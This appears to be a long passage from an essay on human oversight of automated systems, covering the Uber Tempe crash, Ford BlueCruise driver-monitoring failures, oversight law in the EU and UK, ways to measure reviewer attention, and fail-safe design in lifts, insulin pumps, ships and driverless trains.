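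While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. The table shows the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
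| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

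Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's safety drivers had reported encountering them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert the driver when one began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, not just to reduce the impact.

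The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible because their radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

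The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez left herself only about one second, though even two is tight for a driver who first waits to see whether the car will brake.

Uber could have discovered that its drivers were not monitoring the road. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Vasquez had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't show whether a driver watches the road.

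### Who took the blame

The investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez was distracted by her phone and so failed to monitor the road and the automation. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

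Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

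Vasquez was not watching the road, but exactly where she was looking remained in dispute. She first told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's logs showed no activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In one of her examples, Three Mile Island, headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of an important water level and managers had tolerated a recurring fault for weeks. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, raise a similar concern that operators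 remain responsible as their involvement shrinks.

Tempe fits the pattern only in part. Although Vasquez had no control over the software, she could choose where to look, and watching the road was her main job, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. The idea applies better to Uber's managers, who removed the second employee and left the videos unwatched, yet faced no charges.

Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed just after a sudden, highly publicised accident. She does not claim that they always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

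Naming a responsible person can also help. When many people share a decision, each can blame the others, whereas a named person has to answer questions and has a reason to demand better equipment. This works best if that person controls what affects the risk. For Uber's test cars, that would have been a manager with power over staffing, braking and video checks. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so holding a driver responsible doesn't have to excuse the company.

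### Do rules requiring human oversight protect anyone?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. Green also found that because the policies are written as if people can, governments feel safe adopting poor algorithms, then blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

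His evidence mainly concerns people who have a particular case in front of them, so it bears more on how people judge the machine's advice than on whether they remember to check it. Police in London thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's output, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

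Green also criticises a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so it has no purpose if it changes nothing. He argues that if the court distrusted the score, it should have kept it from judges until it was better.

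The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's wrong scores. The staff had other information about the families, which gave them an independent way to spot mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite this and other successes when they warn against dismissing human oversight altogether.

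Override authority can also help when nobody is monitoring, if failures are slow, visible or reported by others, but it offers no protection against a sudden failure such as a crash. Suppose a program wrongly cuts people's benefits and each victim has a 5% chance of complaining to a manager who can switch it off. After 100 wrong decisions, the chance of at least one complaint is over 99%. On average the first complaint comes from the 20th victim, so the manager can limit the harm but not prevent it.

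Green would also keep human oversight, but he would require a government agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before starting. The agency should bear this burden of proof because it chooses the system and can run a trial, whereas a clerk who receives the finished program can do neither.

### Reviews that last seconds

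In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software matched billing codes without using AI and sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. A doctor's signature adds little if matching the codes is enough to decide a claim, and 1.2 seconds is far too short to review a claim that needs medical judgement.

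In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call alleged that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing during the war in Gaza. They relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check might catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a male civilian.

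The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without records of what the analysts checked and how long they took.

### European and British law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both monitoring and the power to override. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "duly monitor its operation" and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

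Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly sets requirements for what a person must be able to do. A system could have a clear display and a working stop button while its overseer looks at neither. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the system's instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of failures that overseers must catch.

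The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. For the uses listed in its Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight duties did not change. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought time. Standards bodies could use some of that time to define what effective monitoring means in practice.

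Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't get a car authorised as self-driving by relying on a driver to watch it. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously, and the company behind the system is responsible for its driving.

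The person still has duties, such as making sure the car is insured. They must also take over when the car issues a valid request, and they lose their immunity if they have not done so by the end of the transition period. The Act does not give this immunity to drivers of partially automated cars. A test car like Uber's would not qualify either, because it needed somebody to watch the road.

The difference partly reflects what each law covers. An employer can give a recruiter an hour to review a rejected application, far longer than a driver has to avoid a pedestrian. The British rule suits cars because it ties legal responsibility to whoever is actually driving. It would make less sense in recruitment, where a person with enough time and information may well catch a bad decision.

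### Testing whether anyone is monitoring

An organisation that relies on human oversight can measure it most directly by planting failures and counting how many of them people catch, as in the experiment with 1,053 Claude Code testers. Airports have done this for years with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A planted failure tests the whole sequence from looking to acting, as long as the person has to respond as they would to a real one.

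A reviewer would have to catch 29 planted failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that their catch rate was above 90%. Planting failures that often may make the reviewer more alert than real failures would. The test also covers only the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant. Companies can't plant dangerous failures on public roads, so they have to test safety drivers in simulators or on test tracks.

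Review times are easy to collect because most software already records them. A very short review is good evidence that nobody examined the case, but a long one is weak evidence that somebody did, since the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. If an employer sets a minimum time, some reviewers will wait that long before clicking.

Override rates are the easiest to misread because they don't show whether the reviewer overruled the right decisions. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A perfect reviewer overrules those 50 and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrules 50 at random corrects two or three and makes about 47 correct decisions wrong, leaving roughly 95 errors. Both have an override rate of 5%, so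 both would meet an override quota equally well.

To tell those two reviewers apart, somebody has to find out later who was right. A hospital can often do this, because a biopsy or later scan may show whether a patient had a tumour. It is much harder for a court, because a defendant kept in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

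## Devices that check whether the supervisor is attentive

A planted failure shows whether a supervisor was monitoring at one moment. To cover the hours between planted failures, engineers fit devices that check the supervisor continuously or every few minutes. Each device senses something that attentive people usually do, such as holding a pedal down or facing the road, because it can't sense attention itself. A person can do that one thing without monitoring anything.

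### Pedals, buttons and bridge alarms

The simplest devices check that somebody is there. A train's *dead man's handle* is a lever or pedal that the driver must keep pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. However, an unconscious driver may not let go. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had held the pedal in place. The train took a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing him and six passengers. A guard further back had an emergency brake but did not use it.

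A driver can also keep pressing the control without paying attention. In 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven passengers. Investigators thought the driver had probably lost awareness of the task, perhaps in a microsleep (a few seconds of involuntary sleep), with his hand still on the controller. The operator later fitted its trams with cameras that detect closing eyes.

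A *vigilance device* requires a fresh action instead of steady pressure. On many British trains, a warning sounds about once a minute, and the driver has a few seconds to release the pedal and press it again before the brakes come on. An unconscious driver would fail this check. But a driver who answered every warning in an eight-hour shift would press the pedal about 480 times, and an action repeated that often becomes a reflex. Pressing the pedal shows that the driver can respond to a sound, but not that the driver saw the last signal or understood it.

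Ships have a slower version, the bridge navigational watch alarm. Under the international standard, the officer on watch has to press a button every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If the officer doesn't press it in time, a light flashes, and an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, the alarm sounds in the cabin of the captain or a backup officer.

At the longest setting, 12 and a half minutes can pass before anyone else knows that the officer is asleep. A ship at 16 knots covers about 6 kilometres in that time. The shortest setting cuts the distance to 1.7 kilometres, which may still be too far in a narrow fjord. It also requires 20 presses an hour instead of five, which gives officers more reason to turn the alarm off, as it was on the *NCL Salten*.

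### Hands and eyes

Many partially automated cars infer attention by measuring torque, the small twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Tesla in the 2016 truck crash mentioned earlier had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of its last trip and detected torque for 25 seconds in total. The driver's hands may have been on the wheel for longer, because a hand can rest there without twisting it. A weight hung on the wheel can also produce torque when the driver's hands are off it.

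The early warnings also gave drivers a lot of time. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) estimates the timing of Tesla's warnings from owners' videos. The first beeps came about 15 seconds after the first message to hold the wheel, by which time a car at 120 km/h has travelled half a kilometre. The Tesla began to slow down after about 30 seconds.

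A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes gives much more direct evidence than a torque sensor, because it can show that the driver has looked down at a phone. But it measures only the direction of the gaze, so a driver who is daydreaming or drunk may pass. The designer also has to decide how long the driver can look away, and how long they must look back before they count as attentive again. These choices can matter a great deal, as two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed.

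### The San Antonio crash

Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column checked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gave a warning, which became more insistent if the driver did not look back. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

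A driver could therefore look at the road for a fifth of a second in every five seconds, or about 4% of the time, and never receive a warning.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford, hit a Honda that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The table shows the NTSB's account of where he was looking, with the distance left to the Honda at that speed.

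| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start of the look |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 metres |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 metres |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 metres |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 metres |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 metres |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 metres |

The driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes about 70 metres, so when he first looked up he had about a second and a half to start braking. That first look lasted 0.4 seconds, which the investigators judged too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard. But it restarted the monitoring system's count, and the system classed him as attentive for all five seconds.

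The car had warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The second warning came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. He looked at the road, as the warning required, and then back at the screen. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The driver was almost the only protection against hitting a stationary car, and he may not have realised how much his attention mattered. Ford had designed the car's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, because mistaking a sign or bridge for a stopped car could cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reliably recognise a stationary car at such a speed in the dark.

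### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was traveling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both of them died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered.

The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the Ford's driver had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a picture taken by the same camera two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark object, mostly outside the frame, at the top of the steering wheel.

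In November 2024, investigators seated a man in a parked car of the same model, matched his position to hers and had him hold a phone where she had held the object. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as on the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not detect an object above the wheel that blocked the driver's view. When he looked at the top of the wheel without holding a phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

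The test involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often. Investigators never obtained the driver's phone, so they concluded only that she had probably been using it. She had also been drinking, and tests found cannabis in her blood. The camera was not designed to detect alcohol or cannabis use.

### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's response

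The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time its warnings to keep glances away short. It asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require the same of all new partially automated cars, along with better records of what the automation and driver were doing before a crash. It also wanted the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines, including top speeds that match what the systems can handle.

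Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. If manufacturers don't hear about fatal crashes, public crash counts will be a poor guide to whether driver monitoring works.

The NTSB also asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and to limit how far above the speed limit the system will go. According to Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Ford already requires emergency braking to be on in version 1.4 and later. That requirement would not have helped in these crashes, since emergency braking was on in both cars. Driving slower might have helped, since the investigators concluded that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or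 reduce the force of the crash.

Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and stressed that the investigation found no equipment failures in BlueCruise. Noble reports that it also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. The driver of the stationary Honda was very drunk, which may explain why he had stopped there but not why the Ford's driver failed to see him.

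Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can force Ford to make changes. It had upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, according to CBT News. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the two crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of the system, Reuters' Shepardson reported.

### Do reminders work?

Reminders change what people do. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied truck drivers whose cabs had cameras that detected closing eyes and other signs of drowsiness. Compared with silent recording, an alarm in the cab reduced these events by about 66%. When the employer also received the recordings and could follow them up, the reduction was about 95%. This suggests that much of a reminder's effect comes from knowing that somebody will act on it. The study measured drowsy episodes rather than crashes.

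The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has studied attention reminders in partially automated cars. In a test-track experiment, drivers returned their attention to driving sooner when early warnings combined two kinds of signal, such as a sound and a light. In a later study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month and received a warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles of automated driving, on average. In about half the cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not twisting it enough.

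Over the month, the drivers learned how the warnings were timed. They answered the first one with a quick nudge of the wheel, so fewer warnings escalated, and they did other things between warnings. This was a sensible response to a device that rewarded only the nudge. A manufacturer that counted escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. The study covered only 14 drivers and one model of car, so it can't show how common this behavior is.

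A 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues tested whether people who comply with reminders also prevent crashes. Volunteers supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

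With the reminders, drivers were almost certain to look but much less likely to make the right decision, so even perfect driver monitoring would not have prevented those crashes. Half an hour on a closed track may have made drivers unusually trusting, since they could assume that the researchers would keep them safe. But owners can come to expect the same safety after months of uneventful trips.

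### Tesla's recall

The largest use of reminders as a safety remedy came in December 2023, when Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, as Shepardson notes. The recall was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

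NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. Five seconds is longer than the time budget in the opening example of the stationary lorry.

At the same time, the regulator began reviewing whether the recall had worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and the regulator soon listed 20 such cases. It also questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but whether it failed depends on how far the updated cars had driven and how often they would have crashed without it. A reminder that the driver can turn off has the same weakness as a ship's bridge alarm.

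### What safety tests now require

European tests have become stricter than the rules Ford's BlueCruise followed. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, requires more for its top scores. According to the NTSB's summary, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. A look at the road must last two seconds to restart the count, ten times as long as in BlueCruise. The car must also detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

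The San Antonio driver, who looked away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds, would probably have broken the ten-second limit. But a determined driver could still restart the count repeatedly by looking away for 2.9 seconds and then back for two, and so watch the road for only 41% of the drive. That is about ten times the 4% that BlueCruise allowed, and two seconds is long enough to notice a stopped car.

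The IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. Its testers check whether the car detects averted eyes, a driver holding a phone-shaped object, or a weight on the steering wheel. To earn a good rating for warnings, a system must give at least two kinds within 15 seconds. Of the first 14 systems rated, 11 were poor and only one was acceptable. Scores should improve, because manufacturers respond to ratings. Most emergencies allow far less than 15 seconds, though, so a warning that late can break a habit of looking away but can't be relied on to save a driver already close to a hazard.

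These tests measure how well the car detects inattention and how soon it responds, but not whether its drivers catch more failures. Measuring that would require a trial like Victor's, in which people face an unexpected hazard.

### Keeping people involved in the task

A different approach is to change the work so that the supervisor has a reason to pay attention. Cabrall and colleagues sorted the recommendations of influential studies on human supervision. About 70% or more of the studies suggested ways to support the supervisor's thinking or make better use of the surroundings. About half suggested training people or reducing how much they supervise, and fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the role altogether.

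One way to keep drivers engaged is to share the steering with them. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the automation off, and hold the lane less precisely. This lets drivers feel that the system is imperfect and gives them something to do. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura that found better driver engagement with this design, though it works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel. Greater engagement is promising, but it doesn't necessarily mean that drivers catch more failures.

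Car makers also have commercial reasons to offer the opposite. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a second generation of BlueCruise, announced in December 2026, that will drive from highway entrance to exit under the driver's supervision. Other research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with later systems that steered for longer without interruption. Ford's new system may therefore need better monitoring than the old one to keep drivers equally attentive.

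The evidence is stronger for temporarily handing the whole task back to the person. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in the flight simulation with automated gauges described earlier. People detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. The manual period improved detection, not just compliance, but this was a laboratory task in which failures were frequent.

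Rotation gives supervisors a rest before their attention fades. European rules normally limit airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work. British air traffic controllers can normally work for up to two hours before a break. Breaks restored the performance of Mackworth's volunteers, but they may help less in some real jobs. In a 2020 experiment by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners' performance stayed steady for an hour with or without breaks. Screeners see a new bag every few seconds, so the result may not apply to someone watching a display where almost nothing happens.

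### Planting failures to keep people alert

Airports measure screeners' performance by planting weapon images in X-rays, a method called *threat image projection*. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the software shows them whether they caught each planted image. In a 2005 laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

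In the earlier table, a supervisor facing one failure in 10,000 operations caught only 49% of failures. If an employer plants a failure in one of every 200 operations, and the supervisor treats planted and real failures alike, the best threshold for raising an alarm falls, so the supervisor catches about 90% of real failures but raises about 42 false alarms per 1,000 sound operations instead of one.

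Planted failures improve detection only by making supervisors more willing to object, which also produces more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means a one-minute bag search, but much less so if it stops a production line. The calculated gain also assumes that planted failures look like real ones. Screeners who learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library may catch every planted gun and still miss an unfamiliar bomb.

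In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested an easier method than planting failures in live work. They gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback before returning them to searching for rare targets without feedback. The bursts kept people from becoming too reluctant to report a target. An employer could do the same with practice cases at the start of a shift. Neither method helps a driver who has looked away, because both only change how people judge what they see.

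## Systems that run unattended on their own controls

Passenger lifts carry people all day with nobody watching the machinery. The shaft and rails limit where the car can go. If it moves too fast, a mechanical governor triggers brakes that grip the rails, and a fault in the motor's electronics can't disable the governor. Electricity holds the ordinary brake open against a spring, so a power cut also stops the car. Passengers in a stopped car can usually wait safely for help.

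### What must hold when nobody watches

Any system that runs unattended needs the same four things as the lift. It needs limits on its actions to restrict the harm a wrong one can do. It must detect its own faults, because nobody is monitoring it. It must be able to reach a safe state without help. Its checks must keep working when the part they check fails.

A protective device is idle most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore estimate its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails to act when needed. Suppose a switch is meant to cut the fuel to an unattended boiler if the boiler overheats. The switch breaks once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it once a year. A breakage stays hidden for about six months on average, so the switch is out of order 1% of the time and fails about one demand in 100. Chemical engineers usually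 assume that an operator answering an alarm fails ten times as often.

A second identical switch should reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two fail independently. A *common-cause failure* disables both at once. For example, the technician might set both to the wrong temperature, or the same damp might corrode them. If 10% of each switch's failures come from causes that disable every switch, then

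P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The table shows how often a boiler that overheats ten times a year would do so with nothing to cut the fuel.

| Switches | If all failures are independent | If 10% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| 2 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 93 years |
| 3 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 years |

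A third switch adds almost no protection because it shares the weakness of the other two. A spring-loaded valve that releases the pressure would help much more, since it needs no electricity and works in a different way. Testing the switches every month would also help, unless the technician sets them wrongly each time. The 10% figure is an assumption, and engineers rarely have enough data to measure it for a particular device.

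### Insulin while the patient sleeps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they have to take it as a drug. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and too little for several hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An *automated insulin delivery* system adjusts the dose every few minutes. The patient supervises the system, but it keeps adjusting the dose while they sleep.

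A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to an insulin pump. Software predicts glucose levels, allows for insulin still at work from earlier doses, and adjusts the flow. Control-IQ, a widely used system made by Tandem, stops the background flow if it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual threshold for low glucose, within 30 minutes. By day it can also give larger doses to correct high glucose, but its sleep setting turns these off, which limits the harm a wrong adjustment can do overnight.

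Stopping an insulin pump is only a partial safe state. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so a patient who has already had far too much can still develop dangerously low glucose. If the pump stays off too long, the patient risks ketoacidosis. When sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, Control-IQ therefore returns to a preprogrammed background rate. That rate suits an ordinary night but may be too high if glucose was already falling. The system also sounds an alarm, but sleepers often miss alarms.

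A wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one. The same sensor guides the dose and sets off the alarm, so if it reads 150 when the true glucose level is 60, the software may give more insulin while the low-glucose alarm stays silent. Dose limits still help because some of them do not depend on the reading. A false low reading is usually less urgent. Sleeping on the sensor can cause one, and the pump then withholds insulin that the patient needs.

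Trials show that these systems improve glucose control on ordinary nights. In 2013 Bergenstal and colleagues tested a pump whose only automatic action was to suspend insulin, for up to two hours, when glucose fell to a set level. All 247 participants had a record of low glucose at night. Over three months, those with automatic suspension averaged 1.5 nighttime low-glucose episodes a week, compared with 2.2 for those without it.

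Systems that also raise the dose help more. Bekiari and colleagues combined 40 trials in 2018 and found that automated delivery increased the time people spent in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) by about 10 percentage points over the whole day and 15 points overnight, which is more than an hour of an eight-hour night. Glucose is easier to control at night because people aren't eating or exercising.

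In 2019, Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of Control-IQ with 168 people. Automation added 11 percentage points to time in range, or more than two and a half hours a day, and cut time below 70 mg/dL by about 13 minutes a day. The second gain looks small partly because the comparison group, who already had pumps and sensors, spent only about half an hour a day below that level.

A trial this small provides little evidence about rare disasters. Nobody in the trial had a severe low, but the 112 people using automation contributed only 56 person-years. Even if the true rate were one severe low per 19 person-years, about one in 20 trials with that much automation use would record none. One person using automation did develop ketoacidosis, after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed. The software can increase the dose but can't directly detect whether the insulin reaches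 the body.

Recalls have exposed faults that trials were too small or too short to find. In 2020 Medtronic recalled more than 322,000 insulin pumps, including an automated model, because a ring holding the cartridge could break. The pump could deliver too much or too little insulin, whatever dose the software had chosen. The company had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until insulin stopped. Tandem had received 224 reports of injury, although the app did not choose the automatic doses.

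Sensors and alarms have failed too. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about 3 million of its sensors in the United States might read too low for long periods. It had received reports worldwide of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the problem. Many users of these sensors choose their own doses, so the figures do not measure the risk of automation. In the same year Dexcom recalled handheld receivers whose speakers could fail, which would leave a sleeping patient without an audible alarm.

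Together, the trials and injury reports suggest that much of the remaining risk arises when the dosing software lacks something it depends on, such as an accurate glucose reading, an intact pump or a charged battery. However, the injury reports do not prove that a fault caused each injury, and injecting insulin by hand also has dangers.

### Ships, trains and aircraft

Many cargo ships leave the engine room empty at night. International rules allow this if the ship can detect fires and flooding, start a standby generator and send alarms to the duty engineer's cabin. If that engineer does not respond within a set time, the system calls the other engineers. The rules also require machinery in immediate danger to shut down automatically, but they restrict this for the main engine because a ship without power can drift onto rocks.

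The cruise ship *Viking Sky* nearly ran aground in a storm off Norway in March 2019, with nearly 1,400 people aboard. All three of its working generators had too little lubricating oil. As the ship rolled, the oil pressure dropped and automatic controls shut down the engines to prevent damage. Having three generators gave little more protection than having one, because low oil and the same waves affected them all. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored some power. The crew was on duty, so this was not a failure of unattended operation, but the same controls protect ships with unattended engine rooms.

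A driverless metro can reach a safe state much more easily. If the train loses contact with the signalling system or detects a serious fault, it brakes, and the signals keep other trains away. Lille has run driverless trains since 1983. Control-room staff still monitor the line and can talk to passengers, because people can't stay in a stopped train indefinitely, especially if there is smoke in the tunnel.

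A driverless train still has to detect its own faults. In June 2019, one at a terminus in Yokohama, Japan, set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The control equipment behaved as though the train had reversed, and nothing stopped it in the 25 metres or so before the buffers. A separate check on which way the wheels were turning could have detected the error.

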